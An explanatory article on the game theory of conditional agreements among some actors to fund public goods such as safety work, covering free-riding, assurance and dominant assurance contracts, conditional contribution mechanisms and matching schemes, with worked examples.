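# Conditional agreements among some actors to fund public goods such as safety

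## What is a conditional agreement among only some of the actors?

A conditional agreement to fund a public good is a deal in which each party commits to paying on the condition that certain others pay too. Often some of those who stand to benefit are outside the deal and pay nothing. For example, a few governments might finance disease surveillance that protects the whole world, or a few companies might pay for accident research that all their competitors can read. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why such a deal can still be worth signing, and why the same parties might well pay nothing without the condition.

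### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it without using it up and whether or not they paid for it. Street lighting, lighthouses and clean air are among the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. One ship steering by a lighthouse leaves just as much light for the next, and the keeper can't easily hide the light from a captain who never chipped in. (Goods differ in how easily an owner can shut non-payers out, which economists call excludability. One person watching a play doesn't use it up for the others either, but theatres have doors.)

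This creates a temptation to free-ride, that is, to enjoy a good that others pay for while paying nothing oneself. A shipowner can reason that if the others pay for the lighthouse, the light will be there anyway, and if they don't, one contribution won't build it, so it is better to keep the money either way. If every shipowner reasons like this, there is no lighthouse, and all of them are worse off than if they had all paid. Nobody is free-riding in that case, because there is no lighthouse to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this failure from a milder one, in which some people pay, others free-ride, and the group produces the good inefficiently.

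### Six actors and a payment of 10

Suppose there are six actors, which could be companies or governments, and each can pay 10 to support some shared safety work. Each payment gives every actor, including the payer, a benefit of 4. The group therefore gets 24 in benefits from a payment of 10, but the actor who paid gets back only 4 and so loses 6.

If k of the six actors pay 10 each, every actor receives 4k, so a payer nets 4k − 10 and a non-payer nets 4k. A lone payer is therefore 6 worse off than if nobody had paid, but if all six pay, each is 14 better off.

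| Payers (k) | Each payer nets | Each non-payer nets | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 84 |

If two others pay, an actor gets 8 by staying out and 2 by joining as the third payer. If all five others pay, it gets 20 by staying out and 14 by joining. Paying always leaves the actor 6 worse off, because it pays 10 and gets 4 back. Paying nothing is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do.

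When all six follow it, they end up in the top row of the table with 0 each. Nobody then starts paying, because an actor that paid alone would drop to −6. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no actor can do better by changing only its own choice. It is named after the mathematician John Nash. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. All six actors would rather be in the bottom row with 14 each, but that row isn't an equilibrium, since any one of them could get 20 by dropping out.

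The two-person version of this trap is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) examines what happens with more people. It starts from hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did, though one of them said that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Cooperation between two people fails unless both take part, but in a larger group some members can cooperate without the rest. Schelling considered it especially important to know the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. That size is three in the six-actor example, because two payers lose 2 each and three payers gain 2 each.

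Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, give a formula for the same threshold. Write *a* for what each actor gets back per unit that anyone pays, *w* for the amount each member pays in, *s* for the number of members, and *c* for the cost of running the agreement, which the members split. Members gain if

*a·s·w − c/s > w*.

With no running cost, this simplifies to *a·s* > 1. Here *a* is 0.4, so *s* must exceed 2.5, which means at least three members are needed. A modest running cost may not change that minimum. In one of their laboratory set-ups, *a* was also 0.4, each player had 20 to contribute and the organisation cost 2. Two members would have ended with 15 each, less than the 20 they started with, while three would have ended with about 23.3 each.

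That formula leaves out the total number of actors because the six-actor example involves a good like a lighthouse, where each actor's benefit doesn't shrink as more actors share it. If sixty actors benefited instead of six, and each payment still gave every one of them 4, three payers would still come out ahead. Schelling contrasts such goods with whaling, where a few crews that limit their catch gain nothing if enough others go on hunting freely, so the outcome depends on how many crews stay outside the agreement.

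### The basic device

If only three of the six actors, A, B and C, will sign an agreement, they form a partial coalition, meaning a group of contributors that doesn't include everyone who benefits. Each makes a conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to contribute if particular others contribute stated amounts. A promises to pay 10 if B and C each pay 10, and B and C make matching promises.

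Without the promises, if A expected B and C to pay, it would see that it could get 2 by joining them or 8 by staying out, so it would stay out. With the promises, if A refuses, B and C keep their money too, and A gets 0. A now chooses between 2 and 0, and so do B and C. The promises change neither the cost nor the value of the safety work. They only remove the option of getting 8 by staying out while the others pay.

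Each of the three is now pivotal because its decision alone determines whether the agreement activates. David Hume argued in the *Treatise* of 1739–40, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each can see that if he fails in his part, the immediate result is "the abandoning the whole project". He thought a thousand neighbours could not reach such an agreement, partly because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. A conditional commitment puts A, B and C in the position of the two neighbours, even though others also benefit.

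Signing is also safe. If B and C sign, A gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If either of them refuses, nobody pays, whatever A does. Kosfeld and colleagues point out, in their own version of the game, that everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, because one signature changes nothing if everyone else refuses, but for the same reason nobody would lose anything by signing.

The promises are also circular. If A, B and C each say "I'll pay if you two do", they all keep their word whether all three pay or none does. A working agreement therefore needs an activation condition, the event that puts it into force, such as the third signature. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) handles this with a rule that countries owe the largest combination of contributions that their submitted conditional promises jointly allow. It doesn't much matter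 whether the parties sign one document or several. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that a set of one-sided conditional promises can amount to a joint agreement. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states commit to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states commit to the same.

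A conditional agreement also works when it covers everybody. *Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay et al., 2015) describes ten players with $10 each who can pledge money to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and splits it evenly, so each dollar returns 20 cents to every player. When the players pledge independently, a selfish player pledges nothing. If the referee instead makes everyone contribute the amount of the lowest pledge, a player who pledges the full $10 can't lose by it and may end with as much as $20, so selfish players pledge everything.

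That rule assumes that all ten players must take part, and a single pledge of zero brings everyone's contribution down to zero. No player in the model has a reason to pledge zero, but a real government or company might, because it doesn't value the good or can't get the payment approved at home. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, describe two alternatives when some actors won't accept a rule. Either a higher authority enforces it, or the willing actors agree unanimously to bind only themselves, knowing that others will benefit too. Sovereign states usually have no such authority above them, so they are left with the partial coalition, which may have to be fairly big. If each player gets back 20 cents for every dollar contributed, at least six of the ten players would have to join before the members gained anything.

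### What the promise can depend on

A can word its promise in several ways. It could promise to pay 10 if the pot reaches 30. Assurance contracts use this idea, with organisers collecting the pledges only if enough people make them. A could instead promise to pay if at least two others sign, whoever they are. Treaties often work like this. The High Seas Treaty, on protecting marine life in international waters, needed 60 ratifications to enter into force (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2023). Or A could name its partners and promise to pay if B and C do.

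If every signer pays 10, requiring a pot of 30 is the same as requiring three signers. The two conditions differ if the amounts can vary. One actor paying 20 and another paying 10 would also fill the pot. Every actor would then get 12 in benefits, and the actor that paid 20 would be 8 worse off than if nobody had paid. So a condition on total money doesn't determine how much each actor pays. Unless the agreement also fixes the amounts, three signers could meet a condition on their number by each paying a token sum.

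If A's promise only requires two other signers, C can refuse, hope that D signs instead, and collect 12 from outside the agreement. Naming C in the promise prevents this, because D's money can then no longer replace C's. But it also makes the agreement more rigid, since a single reluctant partner can block it. The design in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* uses conditions based on global totals rather than individual countries' actions, on the grounds that totals are simpler, more flexible to fulfil and more realistic.

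Dafoe and colleagues also count promises that depend on events, not just on other people's actions, as conditional commitments. For instance, A might promise to pay 10 into the safety work if a test finds a dangerous fault. Such a promise may be sensible, but it doesn't reduce free-riding. If the test finds a fault and A pays, B still does best by paying nothing, and A ends up at −6. B's decision doesn't affect the test result, so the promise gives B no new reason to pay. A could instead promise to pay if the test finds a fault and B and C also pay. The test result would then determine whether the money is due, and the condition about B and C would give them a reason to pay.

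### Two difficulties that remain

When A, B and C pay, they net 2 each, while the three actors who signed nothing net 12 each. Schelling imagined such a coalition as "resentful of the free riders" but still better off than without the agreement. Kosfeld and colleagues treat this as a second dilemma, on top of the original one, because everyone gains if somebody forms the agreement but each actor gains more if others form it. The agreement produces half the possible safety work, where before there was none, and half the actors pay for it. A has a good reason to sign if the alternative is no agreement, but a much weaker one if it thinks D might sign in its place. A coalition is stable if nobody would gain by leaving or joining, and this is a separate question from whether its members profit.

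The signers also have to believe two things about the condition. One is that their partners will pay once the agreement activates. A signer can still gain by cheating, since if B and C have already paid, A gets 8 by breaking its word and 2 by keeping it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, such as a penalty for not complying, from "hard" ones that remove the option of backing out. A penalty has to cost A more than the 6 it would save by cheating. A hard device could be as simple as handing the 10 to a third party before the agreement takes effect.

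A must also believe that B and C will keep their money if A refuses. This is plausible with exactly three signers, since B and C would each lose 2 by going ahead without A. But if A suspects that B and C care enough about the safety work to fund it regardless, A is back to comparing 2 with 8, and it stays out. An actor known for paying anyway will have trouble convincing others that it will pay only if they do.

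## How does a threshold change the incentive to pledge?

A and its partners can remove part of that doubt with an assurance contract, which gives an organiser control of the money. If the pledges reach a set threshold by the deadline, the organiser collects them and carries out the project. Otherwise everyone keeps their money or gets it back. B and C no longer have to decide whether to go ahead without A, because they agreed on that beforehand.

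Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Anything lower is useless. If everyone helps, each person gets a payoff of 900. Someone who stays at home while the others build gets 950, and someone who works while the others stay at home loses 100. So people may stay at home either because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope for a free ride. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up, nobody risks losing the 100. But anyone who thinks the others will manage alone can still hope to get 950 by staying at home, unless the mayor will start only if everyone turns up.

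### What refunds can achieve

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) models neighbours who want a streetlight and may each pledge any amount. If the pledges cover the cost, the light is built, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. The paper proves that the equilibria that pass a test of reasonableness produce exactly the core, meaning the outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by acting alone. If the light is worth more to the neighbours in total than it costs, the core contains every outcome in which they build it, their payments add up to exactly the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them.

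Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If both pledge nothing, neither gains by funding the light alone, because that would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6. Pledging nothing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though a bad one for both. But neither neighbour has any reason to pledge more than 0.6, since a smaller pledge always does at least as well. Each can therefore expect the other to cover at most 0.6, so a pledge below 0.4 can't get the light built. Once both rule out such pledges, they end up sharing the cost. The theorem doesn't determine the split, which could be 0.5 each or 0.45 and 0.55. It still holds if the organiser returns any surplus, provided that pledging an extra dollar never raises the pledger's own rebate by more than a dollar.

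This reasoning assumes the neighbours know both the cost of the light and what it is worth to each other, though Bagnoli and Lipman expect small doubts about each other's values to do little harm. Nitzan and Romano (1990) found in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* that when people pledge before they know the cost, they often provide too little of the good in every equilibrium. For some distributions of the cost, even a tiny amount of uncertainty is enough to cause this.

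The good also has to be all-or-nothing. Suppose the neighbours could build two lights, costing 1 and 1.3, and each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth building. But if the pledges add up to 2.3, at least one neighbour has pledged 1.15 or more and could take back 1 while leaving enough for the first light. This neighbour would save 1 and lose only the second light, worth 0.7 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by holding a separate round of pledges for each light, although they need a stricter test of reasonable behaviour to rule out the bad equilibria.

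Most safety work is like a row of streetlights, in that half the money usually buys something useful. A threshold artificially makes funding such work all-or-nothing, and it works only if people believe the organiser would turn down a sum just below it.

### Paying people when the contract fails

In practice, people may not reason their way out of the bad equilibrium. If 25 townspeople must all agree before work on the dike starts, there are over 33 million combinations of yes and no in which nobody could do better by changing only their own answer, and the dike gets built in only one of them. If signing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, only two equilibria remain, in which everybody signs or nobody does. But anyone who expects someone else to refuse would then rather stay at home. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*,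 found that even very small transaction costs could similarly upset the efficient outcome when people first choose whether to take part and then bargain over the good.

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays each signer a small sum if too few people sign. Suppose all six actors from the earlier example must sign, and the organiser promises each signer 1 if the contract fails. An actor that signs gets 14 if the others all sign and 1 if they don't, while an actor that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is the best choice whatever the others do, so in theory the organiser never has to pay. The organiser can make a profit by charging more than the project costs, until competing organisers push the price down. The 2023 essay *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* lists AI safety research among the goods that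 could benefit from such contracts.

This guarantee needs a threshold of 100%, so a single refusal, even a mistaken one, stops the project. With a lower threshold, whether signing is the best choice depends on what the others do. In Tabarrok's model, exactly the required number of actors then sign and the rest free ride, but the model doesn't determine who signs.

### When a signature is decisive

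Suppose the contract needs five of the six actors, and any sixth payment also goes into safety work. An actor thinking about signing can consider how many of the other five will sign:

- If three or fewer sign, the contract fails whatever the actor does, and it gets 0.
- If exactly four sign, the actor is pivotal. It gets 10 by signing and 0 by refusing.
- If all five sign, the contract activates anyway. The actor gets 14 by signing and 20 by refusing.

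Signing is therefore worthwhile if

*10 × P(exactly four others sign) > 6 × P(all five others sign)*.

The same comparison works for any threshold. An actor weighs the gain from being pivotal, multiplied by its probability, against the loss from paying needlessly, multiplied by its probability. If the contract needs all six, no actor can pay needlessly, and none can free ride by refusing, just as A, B and C couldn't.

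With a threshold of five, suppose that the actors can't communicate and that each signs with the same probability *p*. In equilibrium the two sides of the comparison must be equal, since otherwise everyone would strictly prefer to sign or everyone would strictly prefer to refuse. The chance that exactly four of five others sign is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), and the chance that all five do is *p*⁵. Setting 50*p*⁴(1 − *p*) equal to 6*p*⁵ gives *p* = 50/56, or about 89%. The contract then activates about 87% of the time. Other thresholds give very different results:

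| Signatures needed, out of six | Chance that each actor signs | Chance that the contract activates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 13% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 89% | 87% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

A contract that needs fewer signatures succeeds less often here. With a threshold of three, an actor whose signature is needed gains only 2 by signing, while one whose signature is unnecessary loses 6, so most actors wait for somebody else. The bottom row assumes that nobody refuses for an unrelated reason. If each actor had a 5% chance of doing so, all six would sign only about 74% of the time.

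### A thousand people and a 90% threshold

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this calculation to much larger groups. It is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In its main example, each of 1,000 people can either spend $1 on something that only they care about or sign a contract to spend it on a good that they all value. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, $900 goes to the shared good, and any money beyond that is wasted.

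If the contract activates, everyone gets a benefit worth $9, so a signer nets 8 and a non-signer nets 9. Signing gains a person 8 if exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign, and loses them 1 if 900 or more do. In equilibrium,

*8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign)*.

The published calculation has 899 other people instead of 999, which must be a slip, because 900 of 899 people can't sign. With 999, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5% and the contract activates about 33% of the time, matching Forethought's figures. On average 895 people sign, five fewer than the contract needs. Each person can expect to get less than 3 from the contract, compared with 8 if everybody signed.

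Forethought also considers a case with 100 million people. If they value the shared good at 0.1% of private spending, the contract activates with a probability of 99%. If they value it at 0.001%, the published probability is 0.001%, while solving the same equation again gives about 0.1%. Both of these probabilities mean the contract almost always fails, even though its success would give each person a benefit worth $900 for a payment of $1.

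Forethought doubts that failure payments would help. People are tempted to free-ride because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and a payment they receive only if it fails doesn't address that hope. In the six-actor example with a threshold of five, a failure payment of 1 raises each actor's chance of signing only from 89.3% to 89.5%. The payment does stop "nobody signs" from being an equilibrium, so it fixes the assurance problem but barely reduces the free-rider problem.

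Larger payments make the contract more likely to activate. Promising each signer 50 cents on failure would make the 1,000-person contract activate nearly 60% of the time instead of 33%. But the organiser would owe around $450 whenever it failed. Forethought argues that anyone with that much money to spare could spend it directly on the public good.

### How far the pessimism carries over

Whether the contract activates depends partly on the size of the group. With the same 90% threshold and benefit of $9 for each $1 payment, it activates about 97% of the time with 20 people, about 84% with 100, and almost never with 10,000. The number of signers varies more in a larger group, so one person's signature is less likely to decide whether the contract activates.

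A larger group can also make activation more likely, though. If people still value the shared good at 1% of private spending, an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 people raises the chance of activation from 33% to roughly 80%, because a successful contract now gives each person a benefit worth $90. The chance depends on how the benefit compares with the usual variation in the number of signers, which grows only with the square root of the group's size. Among 100 million people, the number of signers typically varies by about 3,000, so a return of 900 to 1 is too small, while 90,000 to 1 is ample.

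The same square root limits what an organiser can raise when people's valuations are private. Tabarrok considers a good that costs nothing to produce and that each person values at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. The organiser's expected profit is highest when the contract requires about half the group to sign, and the contract then succeeds about half the time. In Tabarrok's formula, this profit grows with the square root of the number of people, although he writes that it is proportional to the number itself. The expected profit is about 2 when 100 people together value the good at around 50, and only about 20 when 10,000 people value it at around 5,000.

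By contrast, whether the organiser wastes surplus pledges or spends them on the shared good makes little difference in a large group. Even if the organiser spent them, an unnecessary signer among the 1,000 would get back one cent of value for their dollar. The choice matters more in the six-actor example. With a threshold of five, the contract activates 74% of the time if the organiser wastes a sixth payment and 87% if the payment funds more safety work.

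Another option is to collect only what the project needs. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2023) examines groups that ask for volunteers, do nothing if too few come forward, and otherwise draw the required number by lot. When a project needs a fixed share of the group, its chance of success still falls towards zero as the group grows, but far more slowly than in an unorganised group. In simulations, the chance remains substantial even with tens of thousands of members. The lottery explains only part of this difference, because members of the unorganised groups also lose their effort when a project fails.

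Forethought's model also assumes that everyone decides at the same time, without seeing what the others do. Suppose instead that the six actors announce their decisions publicly in a fixed order, and that five must sign. If the first actor refuses, each of the other five is pivotal and signs, so the contract is certain to activate and the first actor free-rides. Without a fixed order, however, the actors may all hold back, hoping that somebody else will sign.

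Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, examine this kind of waiting over many rounds, where each person's cost is private. Members can see who has already joined, but they can't tell whether the others are stalling or are unwilling to join at all. A project that needs more than one participant always has some chance of succeeding and some chance of stopping for good partway. In a very large group, a project that needs a fixed share of members, however small, is bound to fail. Participants in their model pay when they join and get nothing back if the project stalls. Refunds would remove that risk, though people would still have a reason to let others go first.

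A second attempt after a failed contract might also help because, as Tabarrok points out, the organiser would by then know who had been willing to sign. He leaves open how the prospect of a second round would affect the first. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that some kinds of voluntary one-round mechanism cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good open to all. Forethought has spent less time on designs with several rounds and accepts that one of them might work.

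For a handful of companies or governments, the most doubtful assumption is that everybody signs with the same probability. It is reasonable for a thousand strangers, who have no way to settle which 900 of them should pay. But *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) shows that it is also an equilibrium for exactly the required number to contribute while the rest don't. Six actors who know each other can discuss which five will sign. Once they agree, each of the five is pivotal and has no reason to risk not signing.

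The actors still have to agree on who gets left out. Whoever is left out gets 20 instead of 10, so each actor has a reason to seem uninterested in the safety work. Forethought suggests that future minds might alter their own preferences so that nobody asks them to pay.

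## Can each actor set its own terms for contributing?

The organiser of an assurance contract has to choose a single threshold. Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, points out that an organiser who doesn't know how much people value the good may choose a threshold that brings in nothing. Instead, each actor could state its own terms, and a fixed rule could then determine who pays.

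*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes the simplest version. Each actor names a number and promises to pay if at least that many actors, including itself, pay. The rule finds the largest number K such that at least K actors named K or less, and everyone who named K or less pays. An actor can name 1 to pay whatever the others do, or, in a group of six, name 7 to refuse.

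Suppose the six actors from the earlier example name 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6. All six named 6 or less, so all six pay. If one of the actors that named 6 refuses, only five named 6 or less, four named 5 or less, three named 4 or less and one named 3. Each count is now smaller than the number it has to reach, so nobody pays.

### Offers that others can exploit

Suppose four actors pay, because A and B named 4, C and D named 3, and E and F refused. If A lowers its number to 3, the same four still pay at first, but B can then refuse while A, C and D still have to pay. This raises B's payoff from 6 to 12 and lowers A's from 6 to 2. Reischmann calls an offer like A's new one exploitable. An actor can protect itself by naming exactly the number of actors who currently pay.

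Reischmann and Oechssler assume that the actors play repeatedly. In each round, an actor changes its offer only if the new one isn't exploitable and would leave the actor no worse off if nobody else changed theirs. They prove that all stable outcomes are then Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

In the six-actor example, the stable outcomes have four, five or six payers, so the mechanism can have up to two holdouts. Three payers isn't stable, because D, E and F get 12 each without paying but would get 14 each if all six paid. Each of them can safely name 6, and once all three have done so, everybody pays. With four payers, the two outsiders get 16 each, so they have no reason to join.

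Not every actor has to insist that all six pay. If three promise to pay regardless and the other three pay only if all six do, everyone pays and gets 14. An insistent actor that withdrew would get 12, because the other two insistent actors would also stop paying and only three payers would remain. With only two insistent actors, though, either could withdraw and get 16, because the four unconditional payers would still pay.

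### Offers of different amounts

Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, extend the idea to contributions of any size. Each actor makes two offers of the form "I'll give x if the total is at least y". Reischmann explains why one offer each isn't enough. Suppose all six actors offer to pay 1 if the total reaches 6. Each then nets 1.4, a tenth of what full payment would bring. But an actor that raises its offer alone either pays more while the others still pay 1, or sets a condition that the others don't meet, so nobody pays. With two offers, an actor can keep "1 if the total is 6" and add "10 if the total is 60". It pays nothing extra until the others add a second offer too.

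*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026) allows contributions with several parts, such as emissions cuts combined with research spending. Oechssler concedes that the 2022 paper, subtitled "the general case", covered only goods whose benefit rises linearly with contributions. In the new version, the rule rewrites everyone's offers after each round to match the outcome, and the actors see only the rewritten offers. If actors are cautious in the same way as before, repeated play again leads to efficient outcomes. A single round still has many Nash equilibria, including one in which nobody gives anything extra.

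### Submitting a whole schedule

In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025), each actor submits a complete schedule instead of one or two offers. Here *aᵢ* is what actor *i* contributes beyond what it would give without any agreement, and *a₋ᵢ* is the list of everyone else's contributions. The schedule, called a conditional commitment function *cᵢ*, gives the most that actor *i* agrees to contribute for each possible *a₋ᵢ*. It can have any shape, as long as it never falls when others give more.

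A list of contributions is feasible if it asks nobody for more than their schedule allows:

*F(c) = {a : aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every i}*.

The rule then selects the largest feasible list, in which each actor contributes

*ℓ(c)ᵢ = max{aᵢ : a is in F(c)}*.

There is always a single largest feasible list. Any two feasible lists can be combined by taking the higher of each actor's two contributions. Each actor then faces contributions from the others at least as large as before, so every schedule allows the combined list too.

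Take two companies, X and Y, that can each pay up to 12 for shared safety work. Every unit paid is worth 0.6 to each of them. If X pays *x* and Y pays *y*, X nets 0.6*y* − 0.4*x* and Y nets 0.6*x* − 0.4*y*. Without an agreement, neither pays anything.

Suppose X offers to match whatever Y pays, and Y offers 6 if X pays at least 6 and nothing otherwise. If X pays less than 6, Y pays nothing, so X pays nothing too. If X pays 6 or more, Y pays at most 6 and X pays no more than Y, so both pay exactly 6. The only feasible pairs are (0, 0) and (6, 6). The rule selects (6, 6), and each company nets 1.2.

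Suppose X instead offers 6 if Y pays at least 8, while Y's schedule stays the same. Y never pays more than 6, so X's condition is never met and its schedule allows only 0. Y's schedule then allows only 0 too, so (0, 0) is the only feasible pair. Because the companies asked for different deals, they get nothing, though both would have gained from either one. Y's deal would have given them 1.2 each, and X's would have given X 2.4 and Y 0.4.

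Choosing the largest list determines the outcome when promises are circular, like those of A, B and C. Promises can also contradict each other. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. The first will go only if the second goes, but the second will go only if the first stays at home. Heitzig excludes such cases by banning schedules in which an actor gives less when others give more. He also considers a rule that selects the smallest contributions consistent with the schedules. Under that rule, if actors make simple offers such as "6 if you pay 6", nobody contributes anything extra in any Nash equilibrium.

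Countries could submit their schedules through national laws. In an example from *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, country A passes a law to cut emissions by one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total is at least 30. The four cuts add up to 34, so they all become binding without a treaty. If D's parliament rejected its bill, the total could reach only 26, and none of the cuts would be binding.

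### Which outcomes are stable?

Heitzig first proves that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium of his mechanism if and only if every actor is at least as well off as with no agreement. For X and Y, this includes every pair of contributions in which neither pays more than 1.5 times what the other pays. Actors can sustain such an outcome if each offers its part on the condition that all the others do at least theirs. If one actor then offers less, everyone else's contribution falls to zero, and if it offers more, it gets nothing extra in return.

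This rules out very little, since X and Y could still settle on 6 each, 1 each or nothing. Heitzig therefore turns to strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of actors can all gain by changing their schedules together. Paying 6 each is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because both companies can switch to 12 together and raise their payoffs from 1.2 to 2.4.

His main theorem is that the outcomes of strong Nash equilibria are exactly the core, defined on the assumption that a group acting alone gets nothing extra from anyone outside it. For X and Y, the core consists of the pairs in which one company pays 12 and the other pays between 8 and 12. If one pays 12 and the other pays 8, the first nets nothing and the second nets 4.

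The proof again uses offers that depend on everyone else doing their part. Suppose a group breaks away from a core outcome. If its members all still offer at least as much as before, nobody outside gives more, and the members can't all be better off because core outcomes are efficient. If any member offers less, everyone outside the group gives nothing, and by the definition of the core the group can't make all its members better off on its own. Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight contract also led to the core, but Heitzig's result isn't limited to all-or-nothing goods.

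The theorem doesn't guarantee that the core contains anything. Heitzig proves that the core isn't empty if benefits rise with contributions at a constant or increasing rate, whatever the costs are. Many goods have diminishing returns instead. For these, Reischmann shows that if contributions are made in money, arbitrarily small extra payments are enough to guarantee a stable outcome under his mechanism.

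A stable agreement can harm people outside the mechanism. In one of Heitzig's examples, three competing firms "contribute" by restricting their output. Their best joint plan cuts total output by a third and raises the price from 1.75 to 2.5, which benefits all three firms but hurts their customers.

### Three countries and an unequal burden

Heitzig also applies the mechanism to three countries that can cut emissions. Country *i*'s welfare is *βᵢQ − qᵢ²/(2γᵢ)*, where *Q* is the total cut, *qᵢ* is its own cut, *βᵢ* is its benefit from each unit and a higher *γᵢ* means cheaper cuts. The values of *β* are 1, 1.5 and 2, and those of *γ* are 2, 1 and 1.5. The following figures come from solving his equations:

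| Country | Cut without agreement | Cut that maximises total welfare | Welfare without agreement | Welfare at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.75 | 10 | 25.3 |
| Total | 6.5 | 20.25 | 24.1 | 45.6 |

Country 1 can cut emissions most cheaply but benefits least from each cut. The plan that is best overall therefore requires the largest cuts from country 1 and leaves it worse off than with no agreement, so the plan is outside the core. Heitzig writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could still support the plan, but this claim contradicts his first theorem, because country 1 would prefer no agreement.

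Countries 2 and 3 gain about 27 between them, so they could compensate country 1 for its loss of 5.5. The example doesn't include such payments, although Heitzig's general framework allows them as another kind of contribution. Without these payments, actors that set their own terms may not reach the outcome with the highest total benefit.

### How actors might find a deal

Heitzig's actors don't have to negotiate. They start with schedules that offer nothing, then take turns replacing them. On its turn, an actor picks its favourite outcome among those the others' schedules allow, then offers to accept any outcome at least as good for it. Heitzig proves that if each actor does this once, the result is in the core.

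If X goes first, Y's schedule still offers nothing, so the best X can get is 0. X then offers to pay up to 1.5 times what Y pays, since any such outcome leaves X no worse off than 0. Under that offer, Y does best by paying 8 while X pays 12. The result is in the core, but Y gets 4 and X gets nothing.

Heitzig concedes that such modest behaviour isn't entirely realistic, because an actor that moves early will later see that it could have got more by offering less. He reports, without proof, that the advantage reverses when actors have foresight and commit once, in a known order. X would then offer 8 on the condition that Y pays 12, and keep the whole gain.

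He also studies actors who repeatedly make somewhat less generous offers, chosen partly at random. If the outcomes settle down, they almost surely do so in the core. He conjectures, but does not prove, that they always settle down. In 100 simulations of the three-country example, each covering 30 yearly changes, nearly all came close to the core.

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, AI agents trained by reinforcement learning played a simple public goods game. Agents that could make conditional commitments did significantly better than those that couldn't, but they didn't reach strong equilibria. The paper suggests that the learning algorithm may have been too weak. Some agents also settled on cutting emissions by more than was optimal, because they had been trying out different offers and the rule always selects the largest contributions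 those offers allow.

### Matching and commitment devices

A simpler way to make contributions conditional is to match them. In Guttman's *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), actors first announce the rates at which they'll match each other's contributions, then decide how much to give. Guttman predicts that this will lead to an efficient supply of the public good, without coercion, if the actors are identical and have perfect information. If the other five actors in the earlier example each promised to match A in full, A's payment of 10 would bring in a total of 60 and give A a benefit of 24.

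Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, explain how two countries arrive at the right rates. Suppose country 1 matches at rate *m* and country 2 at rate *n*. A further unit of the good costs country 1 *1/(1 + n)* if it contributes directly, and *m/(1 + m)* if it pays by matching country 2's contributions. As long as matching is cheaper, country 1 raises its rate, and country 2 reasons in the same way. They stop when *mn* = 1, and then

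*1/(1 + m) + 1/(1 + n) = 1*.

The two countries' prices now add up to the full cost of a unit. With *m* = ½ and *n* = 2, country 1 pays a third and country 2 pays two thirds. Each country wants more of the good until its own benefit from another unit equals its price. Together they therefore stop at the efficient amount, where their combined benefit from another unit equals its full cost.

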